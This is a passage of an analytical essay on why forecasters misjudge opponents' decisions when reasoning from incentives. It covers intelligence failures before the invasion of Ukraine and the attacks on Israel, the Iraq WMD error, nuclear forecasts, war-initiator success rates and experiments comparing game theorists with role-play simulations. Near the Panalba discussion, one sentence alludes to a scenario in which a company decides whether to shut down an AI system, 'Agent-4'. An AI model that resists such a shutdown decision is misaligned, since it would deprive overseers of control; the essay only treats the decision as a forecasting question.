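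Israel misjudged both what Hamas wanted and what it could do, and each mistake reinforced the other. Officers who thought that Hamas wanted quiet had little reason to re-examine the plan, and judging the plan unworkable gave them little reason to doubt that Hamas wanted quiet. In its inquiry, the military investigated itself and left out the decisions of the government, which had its own policy of containing Hamas. The inquiry is therefore more useful for learning what officers believed than for explaining why the belief lasted so long.

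### Expert forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine

The best study of the filter applied to a recent event is *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023). It surveyed prominent forecasts, mostly in English, that academics, think-tank analysts and regional specialists made as Russian forces gathered around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. The forecasters overwhelmingly thought a full-scale invasion improbable. A great many argued that Russia would suffer heavy casualties, severe sanctions and isolation, that these would weaken Putin's hold on power, and that he would therefore hold back. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they had made the same forecast, for largely the same reasons.

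The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, published one of the most detailed versions of this argument. Its analysts knew in December 2021 that Russia was assembling a force large enough for a full invasion, and that Western agencies had reportedly intercepted plans for one. In ISW's *Forecast Series* (2022), they still judged that Putin was "very unlikely" to invade unoccupied Ukraine that winter because of the risks and costs he would have to accept. In *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*, Kagan, Bugayova and colleagues doubted an invasion partly because the preparations were so open ("Putin is rarely so obvious"), and suggested that he might be trying to frighten the West into concessions. In an update to the series on 27 January 2022, under the same title, Kagan, Clark and colleagues still expected no full invasion that winter and thought a campaign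 of air and missile strikes considerably more likely than an attempt to take Kyiv.

These forecasters were right that invading would badly harm Russia. Driedger and Polianskii find that the harm was enormous, and that Russia's government had plenty of information beforehand suggesting it would be. They think the forecasters missed Russia's acceptance of risk and its leaders' misplaced certainty, each of which made the other worse. Earlier work by Driedger had found that Russia accepted steadily greater risks in its offensive operations from the mid-2000s to the 2022 invasion, including in Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. Russia's leaders also expected the 2022 invasion to be easier and less damaging than their own information suggested.

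Risk acceptance and misplaced certainty can lead to the same decision. Suppose an invasion has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 80, while doing nothing is worth 0. The invasion loses 8 on average, so a cautious leader would not invade, but one drawn to a large prize might. If the leader instead believes the chance of success is 90%, the invasion seems to be worth 82, and even a cautious leader would order it. An analyst can detect risk acceptance only by studying the gambles a leader has already taken, and misplaced certainty only by finding out what the leader's subordinates are telling him.

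Russia's conduct is good evidence of misplaced certainty. Driedger and Polianskii point out that the government left large reserves in Western institutions, where other governments promptly froze them. They add that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said nobody could have predicted such sanctions. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

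This false confidence also made the analysts' warning signs unreliable. Kagan and colleagues expected Putin to prepare the Russian public for heavy losses before an invasion, so they took the absence of such preparation as a sign that he was not yet getting ready. But a leader who expects to win within days does not need to prepare the public for a long war, so the indicator would have worked only if Putin had agreed with ISW about the costs.

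Driedger and Polianskii see no inherent flaw in forecasting by reasoning about costs and benefits. Such reasoning can account for a leader who likes risk or misjudges the odds, though it may miss decisions that come from emotion or a sense of what is fitting. They attribute the error to an imbalance in the evidence. Well-established research portrayed Russia's rulers as corrupt elites protecting their profits, as fairly careful users of force, and as politicians preoccupied with staying in power, all of which suggested restraint. The signs of recklessness were fewer and easier to explain away. An assassination on foreign soil, for example, could be reckless or calculated.

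They also found that the better forecasts stated their assumptions. One specialist inferred that Russia might not invade if "Putin understands all this, as one hopes he does". Another noted that Russia's elite might have convinced itself that Ukrainians would abandon their government. Readers could see which belief to check. But after any surprise, a cautious forecast looks better than a confident one, and Driedger and Polianskii did not test whether the cautious forecasters were also more accurate on other questions. They call for a larger, more systematic survey.

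Not every expert dismissed the possibility of an invasion. In December, *The Moscow Times* (2021) published a commentary advising NATO to consider that Russia might launch a wider attack. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) examined what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, and found a steady flow of timely, accurate and convincing warnings. German foreign policy officials told her they were still surprised, because they had believed the harm to Russia would be great enough to stop Moscow.

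### What American and British intelligence saw

The American and British governments predicted the attack mainly because they had direct evidence of the preparations. *The Phone Call* (2026), a *Guardian* investigation reprinted in the *Taipei Times*, draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders. Satellites showed tens of thousands of troops moving into position. None of the intercepted military messages mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that would have made little sense without one. Russia was also expanding its reserves. By January 2022 the Americans knew of plans to land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and of lists of Ukrainians to kill, detain or put in charge.

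Gustafson and colleagues add that units sent to Belarus for an exercise in 2021 stayed there with large stocks of ammunition, and that Russia moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border. But the analysts had no firm evidence until late that Putin had made a final decision, and officials named 20 January and 16 February as likely dates for an attack that began on 24 February.

French, German and Ukrainian officials received much of this information and drew a different conclusion. A British defence intelligence official told the *Guardian* that the sceptics began by asking "Why would he?" while the British asked "Why wouldn't he?" According to Gustafson and colleagues, the head of France's armed forces said his analysts expected a conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues regard this as mirror-imaging, because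 the French were right about the cost but assumed Putin would weigh it as they did.

Some of the scepticism had other causes. According to the Taipei Times account, European officials remembered the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003, and the Americans often hid where their best intelligence came from to protect their sources. President Zelensky also feared that talking openly about war would cause panic and wreck Ukraine's economy. His officials had reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and one recalled deciding, like everyone else, that "the safest thing was to agree with the president". A closed circle of advisers can distort the forecast of an attack as well as the decision to launch one.

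Poland's analysts made this error despite knowing the region well. They saw that many of the Russian soldiers in Belarus were new recruits, short of fuel and ammunition, and concluded that the force was a distraction. They also assumed that Russian intelligence would tell Putin that Ukrainians would resist. According to one Western intelligence service, Moscow estimated that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. A weak force made sense to planners who believed that. The Poles changed their minds in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus.

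Denials from Russian officials were even weaker evidence than they seemed, because so few officials knew of the plan. Zelensky's chief of staff spoke often to Dmitry Kozak, the Kremlin official responsible for Ukraine, who appears to have learned of the invasion only three days before it began. If Kozak told him that the American warnings were absurd, he was probably sincere. An analyst who relies on an insider's denial needs to know whether the insider would have been told of the plan.

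American and British analysts made a serious mistake of their own in expecting Kyiv to fall within weeks. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (O'Brien, CSIS) describes the expert community's misjudgement of the two armies as a major analytic failure in its own right. This error probably made the attack easier to predict, because analysts who shared Putin's belief in a quick Russian victory had less reason to ask why he would try. Many of the Europeans understood that the plan was bad and so thought he would not attempt it. Predicting the decision depended on knowing how likely Putin thought success was, and the actual likelihood could mislead.

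### Evidence that should outweigh a motive

An analyst can use an actor's motives to set a starting probability, but should be ready to abandon it when the actor makes preparations that would serve little purpose unless it meant to act. Troops on a border are weak evidence of intent, because a bluffing government has to send them too. Blood supplies and secret lists of future officials are much stronger evidence, because they add little to a bluff unless the other side finds out about them.

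Suppose an analyst gives an invasion a 5% chance because the government would suffer heavy losses, and then learns of preparations that are 20 times as likely if the government intends to invade as if it is bluffing. The odds of invasion rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%. The analyst can make this update without first finding a motive. But the figure of 20 is a judgement, and beliefs about motive can distort such judgements, as they did when Polish analysts saw poorly supplied troops and inferred a diversion. One protection is to ask what the same preparations would mean if the government expected an easy victory.

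Analysts had evidence of costly preparations before the attacks on Israel and Ukraine. For Cuba, the evidence available by 19 September could at most have weakened the assumption that the Soviets would be cautious, and stronger evidence came later. The table lists the premise that proved wrong in each case and the evidence that deserved more weight.

| Case | Why the action seemed too costly | Premise that failed | Evidence that deserved more weight |
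|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | The United States would attack | Beliefs: Khrushchev expected finished missiles to deter an attack. Attitude to risk: he would gamble more than before | Fast shipments, Soviet crews and recent risk-taking in Indonesia; by October, reports pointing to San Cristóbal |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt could not overcome Israel's air force | Aims: Sadat wanted a limited war to restart diplomacy | Troops massed on two fronts and the evacuation of Soviet families |
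| Israel, 2023 | Hamas would lose quiet and economic gains | Aims: Hamas did not put these first. Israel also underestimated its capability | The attack plan and an exercise that matched it |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia would face heavy losses, sanctions and a hard occupation | Beliefs: Putin expected a quick win. Attitude to risk: he accepted large gambles. Decision process: few people could challenge the plan | Blood supplies, ammunition left in Belarus and plans for a new government |

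## Threats that never came, welcome surprises and a fair count

Before the attacks on Israel and Ukraine, and before the missiles reached Cuba, analysts expected restraint because they thought acting would hurt the actor more than it helped. Analysts also make the opposite mistake of predicting that an actor will do something because it would benefit, when the actor never does it. Governments rarely hold inquiries into attacks that did not take place, so these errors are easy to forget. To judge how far to trust reasoning from incentives, a forecaster has to count them too.

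### Why most countries never built the bomb

On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world where as many as 25 countries had the weapons. He reasoned partly from motive, since no people readily accepts defeat, and partly from capability, since a country could develop a bomb more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb after 10 or 15 tests.

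By 1970 China had openly joined the four existing nuclear powers, and Israel had probably built its first weapons in secret. India tested a device in 1974. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy feared there would be by 1970.

But Kennedy had attached a condition, "unless we are successful", meaning successful in negotiating the test ban. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) replaces those words with an ellipsis, which turns a warning into a plain prediction. Kennedy was arguing for the ban, and in another speech that year, which the Carnegie Endowment (2003) reprints, he said it would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of the weapons. He got part of what he wanted in August 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all tests except those underground. In 1968 governments began signing a broader treaty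 under which most countries have since promised not to build nuclear weapons. The forecast is hard to score because nobody knows how many countries would have built them without these treaties.

The incentives to build a bomb were also weaker than they looked. Countries that could have built one mostly wanted security, and many had another way to get it. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they began to explore nuclear weapons. A bomb might also have frightened a country's neighbours into building their own. A government may prefer to go without nuclear weapons as long as it expects its neighbours to do the same, just as a laboratory will pause if it trusts its rival to pause. An analyst who considered only the advantage of having a bomb would have missed that a country could be better off if nobody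 in its region had one.

### Two losing bets on nuclear terrorism

Graham Allison, the political scientist who proposed the three models of government decision-making, later made a more precise forecast. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) warned that unless Washington changed course quickly, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead". In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) reports that he bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before the end of 2014. He lost the bet, and in the 2018 article he describes the original forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world. That is a broader claim than the 2004 article made, and it should have been more likely to come true.

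Allison does not accept that he was wrong. He compares the decade to one toss of a coin with a 51% chance of heads. One tail, meaning a decade without an attack, proves little, two in a row would happen about a quarter of the time, and it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to refute the estimate. The arithmetic is right if the only aim is to reject 51%, since the chance of no attack falls below 5% only after five decades. But forecasters usually have to choose between rival estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 5% a decade. Two quiet decades would have a 24% chance if Allison is right and a 90% chance if the sceptic is, so they should shift the odds in the sceptic's favour by a factor of nearly four.

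Allison could excuse the first forecast because it was conditional on governments doing no more than they were already doing, and they did much more. They removed all the material usable in nuclear weapons from over a dozen countries, and American forces killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. But Allison knew all this in 2018, when he again put the chance of an attack somewhere in the world at 51% or more, this time by the end of 2024, and no attack came. When he made this second forecast, he admitted that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy, and argued that with consequences this grave, it mattered little whether the odds were 51% or 15%.

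Allison attributes the lack of attacks mostly to terrorists' lack of organisational capability, meaning people who can plan and run a complicated operation. The planner of the September 2001 attacks was a rare exception. Allison thinks that more people want to attack the United States than in 2001, and that weapons and targets are easy to find. An analyst can find groups with a motive for mass killing, as Aum Shinrikyo had, but motive is only one of the four things that Allison thinks an attack requires. He warned that the lack of attacks could end suddenly if terrorists became more skilled.

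### What Iraq's obstruction seemed to prove

Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Western intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving his nuclear programme. After the war, investigators found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. The agencies had relied heavily on reasoning about Saddam's motives. Sanctions were ruining Iraq's economy, and if he had no weapons, he could apparently have ended the sanctions by letting United Nations inspectors confirm it. He obstructed the inspectors, so analysts concluded that he was hiding something. They had in effect used a hard filter to rule out the scenario in which a ruler with no weapons obstructs inspectors anyway.

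Jervis examined the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He found that analysts had argued fiercely over details, such as the purpose of some aluminium tubes, but had never offered a different general explanation of Saddam's behaviour. Opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world had not offered one either. The link between obstruction and forbidden weapons seemed so obvious that nobody explicitly defended it.

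Jervis also noticed that Saddam's conduct in the eighteen months before the war made it almost certain that the United States would overthrow him. Being overthrown was against his interests whether or not he had weapons. The analysts should have been curious about his conduct, because the theory that he was hiding weapons did not explain it either.

Later research suggests some reasons. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had no good option between 1991 and 2003. Revealing more about their old programmes was unlikely to get the sanctions lifted, and continued denial would not work either. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons it had never declared, which made it hard to prove they were gone. She adds that the regime had trouble controlling its own officials, who did not always share its aims or pass on what they knew. After his capture, Saddam told an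 American interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the faulty inference mattered. Suppose an analyst starts with a 70% chance that Iraq has forbidden weapons, and thinks Saddam would obstruct the inspectors 95% of the time if he had them. If he would obstruct the inspectors only 10% of the time without weapons, obstruction raises the chance of weapons to about 96%. If he had other reasons to obstruct them and would do so 60% of the time even without weapons, the chance rises only to about 79%.

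Jervis reached a similar conclusion without the numbers. The evidence was strong enough to win a civil case against Saddam but not to convict him of a crime, and considering other explanations would probably have made the agencies less certain without changing their verdict. It might not have prevented the war either, since Jervis thinks President Bush would still have wanted to invade, though with less support. Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty about Iraq's programmes supported the consensus in Washington for a preventive war.

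### Concessions that looked too generous

In November 1977 Anwar Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to go to Israel's parliament to discuss peace. Ten days later he was in Jerusalem. Egypt and Israel were still formally at war, and he had no promise of anything in return. His foreign minister resigned, and other Arab governments were furious. Israel's chief of staff had warned in a newspaper interview that the offer might be cover for another attack.

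A forecaster could easily have ruled out Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem as too risky for him. But he still wanted a deal that would return Egypt's land, the aim he had fought for in 1973. A forecaster who kept that aim in mind could not have predicted the trip, but would have had less reason to call it impossible. Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979 and had recovered nearly all of the Sinai peninsula by 1982. The risks were also real, since Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981.

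In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. He wanted to spend less on the military and more on reviving the economy, and he thought Soviet security would improve if the West was less afraid. An analyst who assumed that great powers trade concessions would have expected him to ask the West for matching cuts, but he did not. He may also have been too optimistic, an error of judgement that can lead to peace as well as war. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, suggests that leaders who feel they must act sometimes exaggerate their ability to succeed, as Gorbachev arguably did in trying to end the Cold War.

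South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, decided to dismantle them and told the world only in 1993, after the work was finished. The bombs had lost much of their purpose once Cuban troops began leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat faded, and keeping them would have made it harder to end the country's isolation. Some observers also suspect that the white minority government did not want its successor to inherit them.

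None of these leaders ignored his country's interests. Outsiders would have misjudged them by misreading what they wanted or missing a change in circumstances, and analysts miss attacks for the same reasons. These cases are a reason to use a soft filter on hopeful scenarios too, because a government that considers a generous offer impossible may treat a real one as a trick.

### Profitable technologies left alone

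AI forecasters also filter by incentive when they dismiss scenarios in which developers hold back, on the grounds that nobody would turn down that much money. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects possible counterexamples, in which an actor could have expected large gains from a technology but left it alone because it would have harmed other people or because of ethical concerns.

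Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. They cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming) and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment). In a wider list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It attributes the restraint in pursuing geoengineering partly to scientists.

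The benefits of a cooler climate would be spread across the world, so a country that paid for geoengineering would receive only part of the gain, and it might take all the blame for a drought that followed. Its own incentive could be far smaller than the estimated trillion dollars, or even negative. An AI company that releases a better model can charge its customers directly, so it has a stronger reason to go ahead.

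AI Impacts also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its list cannot show how common restraint is. For every profitable technology that people left alone, there may be fifty that they developed as fast as they could. But the cases show that a large potential profit does not guarantee that somebody will pursue it. AI companies have also sometimes delayed a product they could have sold.

### Counting the forecasts that nobody remembers

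A list of famous surprises is biased the other way, because it includes the times analysts expected restraint and were wrong but leaves out the times they were right. In the spring of 1973, for example, Egyptian preparations alarmed Israel, but military intelligence rated war unlikely. The army's chief of staff took precautions anyway, and no attack came. Military intelligence relied on the same reasoning in October and was wrong, and its success in the spring had probably made its chiefs more confident in that reasoning.

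There are many missing cases. According to an essay on theories of war published by IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, most pairs of states never fought each other, even though some had real conflicts of interest. For most pairs, a forecaster who said every year that war would do too much damage to be worthwhile would have been right every time.

Warnings have a poor record too, though figures are usually hard to find. False reports of missiles in Cuba, for example, went on for years. After the September 2001 attacks, people asked why officials had not followed up signs that suspicious students were taking flying lessons. Jervis replied that a review of all the intelligence would find many other alarms that had looked just as serious. If the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, he wrote, people would be complaining about missed warnings from truck-driving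 schools.

Suppose there are 1,000 disputes in which an outside analyst judges that war would do the parties more harm than good, and 20 of them lead to war. An analyst who always forecasts peace would be right 98% of the time but miss every war. If leaders made a serious miscalculation before 15 of the 20 wars, then miscalculation preceded three-quarters of the wars, but a miscalculated war followed only 1.5% of the disputes. People who trust incentives and people who expect error can therefore cite the same record without contradicting each other.

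The probabilities an analyst gives reveal more than the share of correct forecasts. If the analyst had given each dispute a 0.5% chance of war, the expected number of wars would have been about five. There were 20, so the estimates would have been four times too low, even though the forecast of peace was nearly always right. A hard filter would have put the expected number at zero.

### How often states that start wars win

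Wars are easier to count than warnings. In the working paper *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut examined 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They assumed that states start wars to win them, so a defeat points to a mistake. Before 1900 the states that started wars won 73% of them, but since 1945 they have won only about a third. Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions to go to war.

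Other researchers have found quite different figures. Bueno de Mesquita counted 42 victories for initiators in 58 wars and treated this as evidence that leaders go to war for a purpose. Wang and Ray, whom Lindley and Schildkraut cite, studied only wars involving great powers and found that initiators did better in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than before. Lebow separates winning on the battlefield from achieving the political aim of the war, and the second is more relevant to someone forecasting from motives.

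| Study | Wars counted | How often the initiator succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita | 58 wars between states, 1815–1974 | Won 72% |
| Lindley and Schildkraut | 79 wars between states, 1815–1991 | Won 55% overall, 43% after 1900 and 33% after 1945 |
| Wang and Ray | Great-power wars, 1495–1991 | Won 52–56% in the first three centuries, 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth |
| Lebow | Wars of rising and great powers since 1648 | Won about half; achieved political goals in about a quarter |

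Some of the disagreement comes from deciding who started a war. The two main databases list different initiators in 22 of Lindley and Schildkraut's 79 wars, and one lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it lists whichever state took the first military action. Lindley and Schildkraut got an overall success rate between 46% and 62%, depending on the rules they used, but the rate fell after 1900 under every set of rules.

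The figure for wars since 1945 is also based on only 23 cases. Initiators won seven or eight, depending on the database, and lost nine. The rest ended in draws, compromises or unclear results, so it would be wrong to say that initiators lost two-thirds of these wars.

Countries that started wars won about 61% of the time when no other country joined later, but only 37% of the time when one did. This suggests checking whether a leader wrongly believes the victim will have to fight alone. The political scientist Reiter argues that democratic leaders get better information than autocrats and are therefore better at picking wars they can win.

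### Why a lost war can follow a sound decision

Leaders can lose a war even if they judged the odds correctly. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a leader, defeat is worth −30 and peace is worth 0. With a one in three chance of winning, war is worth about 13 on average, so a leader who cares only about averages should fight. If many leaders faced this choice and all judged the odds correctly, they would still lose about two-thirds of their wars. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that there is no reason for luck to favour defenders, or for initiators to have become unluckier over time. That is a good reply to someone who blames bad luck for the decline, but leaders who accept poor odds for a large prize will lose most of their wars even with average luck.

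A leader may also gain something from a war without winning it. Lindley and Schildkraut discuss Sadat's 1973 war and wars that leaders start to rally support at home, but argue that victory would normally have served the leaders' aims better. Sadat would have preferred to win, but he was choosing between a limited war and leaving Israel in control of the land. Japan's leaders in 1941 likewise compared war with giving up China. An analyst judging such a decision has to compare the war with the leader's other options, not with a victory that was out of reach.

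The wars that countries fight are also a biased sample of the threats they make. When both sides can see who would win, the weaker one has a reason to give way, as Fearon's bargaining argument implies. Suppose a state threatens 100 opponents, 60 give in, and it wins 14 of the 40 wars that follow. It has won only 35% of its wars but got its way in 74% of the disputes. A database of wars would leave out the 60 easiest victories. A high success rate also would not prove that leaders think clearly, because a careless leader who picks on weak neighbours can win repeatedly.

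Lebow avoids some of these problems by looking for the mistakes themselves. He studied 88 significant uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders often had the information they needed but ignored it, planned only for the opening stage of a conflict, or made no serious attempt to weigh likely gains against losses. These mistakes are better evidence of faulty decisions than a defeat is, although a historian who knows that a war went badly may find it easier to see mistakes behind it.

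Lebow's count still covers only cases where leaders used force, so it is open to Jervis's objection that leaders who stayed at peace may have made the same mistakes. Lebow acknowledges that miscalculation can keep the peace, for example when a government overestimates its enemy and backs down, but he does not study those cases.

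## Experiments on predicting other people's decisions

Anyone who uses an incentive filter assumes they can roughly predict how other people will decide. The historical record is a poor test of this ability, because nobody can go back to 1962 and collect forecasts from more analysts using different methods. Kesten Green, the forecasting researcher who questioned Bueno de Mesquita's accuracy figures, tested it by disguising real conflicts and asking people to predict how each one ended.

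Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes how a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, tried to predict what its competitors would do after the government broke up the state generator in 1999. Contact's executives played the competitors' managers in a series of trading simulations, but ignored the results because they clashed so badly with the executives' own ideas of how those companies would behave. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the simulations had been right, as the company found out "to our cost", and that game theory had been no help. The executives had rejected an accurate forecast because it didn't fit the incentives they saw. But this is one manager's recollection, and Green's experiments are better evidence.

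### Eight disguised conflicts

Green gave participants a description of a conflict, an account of each party's role and a list of possible decisions. He changed names and other details in most of the descriptions, and in the later experiments he excluded anyone who identified the real case. Some students simply chose the decision they thought most likely, and game theorists did the same using whatever expertise they thought relevant. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts, knowing he would publish their names.

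Other students took part in simulated interactions. For a pay dispute between nurses and a hospital, Green put five students in each group: two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each student read a description of their role and adopted it before reading about the dispute. The two sides met, argued and held private discussions, and if they had not settled after half an hour, they had to accept the mediator's help. Green used their final decision as the forecast. The students had no costumes or props, and most had no experience of the job they were playing.

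*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. It left out one of the original six because only one side had taken part in it. Participants chose from a total of 31 options across the eight conflicts, and random guessing would have been right 28% of the time on average.

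| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's managers disagree over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
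| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria argue over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and neither group did much better than chance. Simulated interaction beat both in all eight conflicts. If it were really no better than the game theorists, it would have had only a 1 in 256 chance of beating them every time. Most people don't expect simulated interaction to do better. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to guess how accurate each method was. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

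An analyst who kept only the decision that a typical game theorist thought most likely would have discarded the real decision about 69% of the time. Few people filter that harshly, and choosing one option does not mean considering the others impossible. But one game theorist, who gave a probability for each option in the artists' dispute instead of picking one, gave zero to the Dutch government's actual decision, which was to concede to the artists' demands.

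An actor's earlier behaviour can mislead forecasters, as it could have in the case of the telephone companies. CenturyTel had offered to sell its mobile business to Alltel, which declined and tried to buy the whole company. Alltel later bought the mobile business for $1.65 billion, even though its refusal had suggested that it didn't want that business by itself. Four of the ten simulations of this conflict produced the right outcome, while none of the seven game theorists who forecast it chose correctly.

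Green also found that combining several simulations worked much better than using one. The most common decision among the simulations was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. If each forecast is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of eleven forecasts will be right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time, so asking more people can make the combined forecast less accurate. Simulations of a conflict all use the same description of it, so their errors are not fully independent. In the artists' dispute, the most common result was close to the government's decision but wrong.

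Green's doctoral research also tested structured analogies, a method in which experts list past conflicts similar to the one they are trying to predict, judge how similar each is and work out which decision it suggests. Experts using this method were right 45% of the time, compared with about one in three when experts used no formal method. An analyst who can't assemble people for a simulation could therefore still improve on reasoning from motives by finding out what other people did in similar positions.

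### Where reasoning from self-interest worked

The game theorists did best on the conflict that Green later left out. In it, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a product called Panalba, and the company's interests conflicted with those of the drug's consumers. The game theorists predicted the board's decision 84% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of students playing the board, 34% for students using their own judgement, and 20% for chance.

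Green suggests an explanation based on the work of the economist Herbert Gintis. People tend to behave as self-interested calculators in an anonymous market, but often behave differently when they deal with someone directly. The consumers were not in the room, so the board members had nobody to bargain with, offend or give in to, and they behaved much as a game theorist would expect.

This is only one case, but it suggests that an incentive filter might be most reliable for questions such as whether a company will keep selling a profitable product, which is similar to the question the game theorists considered about Panalba. Whether OpenBrain will shut down Agent-4 is harder to predict, because the answer may depend on an argument between managers and safety staff, a call from the government, or something DeepCent does in the meantime.

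Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated Green's original results without the Panalba conflict. The game theorists' accuracy fell from 37% to 28%, the same as chance, while the role players' accuracy hardly changed, at 61%. He then removed each of the other conflicts in turn, and the role players remained much more accurate every time.

### What eight conflicts can't settle

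Armstrong thought the original experiment had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and had their reputations at stake, whereas many of the role players were students who took part because of the class they were in. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had championed role playing for years, and he and his colleagues had supplied the earlier results for four of the six conflicts. He had also promised Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. He recommended that someone who believed in game theory repeat the work.

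The game theorists may not have used much game theory. Green asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the answers for signs of game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model, so his results don't show that such a model would fail. They also don't contradict Bueno de Mesquita's record, since his models start from experts' estimates. Green's experiments are closer to an intelligent person reading about a conflict and thinking about what each side would want, which is how most people apply an incentive filter.

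The lists of options are a bigger problem for anyone interested in surprises. For six of the eight conflicts, people drew up the list after the conflict had ended, and the real decision was always on it in some form. A forecaster of AI risks has no list that is sure to include the real outcome, and may miss it because nobody thought of it. The role players also saw the list and knew that their decision would have to match one of the options. Green's results therefore measure how well people choose among listed outcomes, and are only weak evidence of how well they think of new ones.

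Some options also matched the actual outcome only roughly. In the pay-grade dispute, two or three of the four could reasonably count as partly right. Green therefore asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. The simulations averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and a random choice 4.1, so the simulations' advantage did not come from strict scoring.

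None of the eight conflicts ended in a catastrophe that both sides would have hated. The closest test of such an outcome is a negotiation Armstrong describes between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley over royalties from a journal. Both stood to lose substantially if the contract was cancelled. Forecasters using their own judgement gave cancellation a 12% chance, while 42% of the role-playing simulations ended in it. The two sides did cancel. A single case can't show that 42% was the better estimate, since something with a 12% chance will sometimes happen. But the role players reached this result, which was bad for both sides, more than three times as often as the outside judges expected. This is perhaps because the role players had to negotiate, and could take offence or run out of time, while the judges could simply assume a sensible deal.

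### Standing in the other person's shoes

One way to try to avoid mirror-imaging is to think harder about how the other person sees the situation. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts. Green and Armstrong asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think about how each party would view the conflict before predicting its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for chance. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

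The likely reason is that the decision in a conflict depends on how each side reacts to the other. A forecaster working alone has to imagine what the union will ask for, how the managers will take it, what the union will make of their reply, and so on. A small error early in this chain can throw off the later predictions. In a simulation, the players see each reaction as it happens. As Kent described it, the mock Kremlin staff he dismissed was solving Soviet problems with nobody playing the other side, so it may have been closer to role thinking than to simulated interaction.

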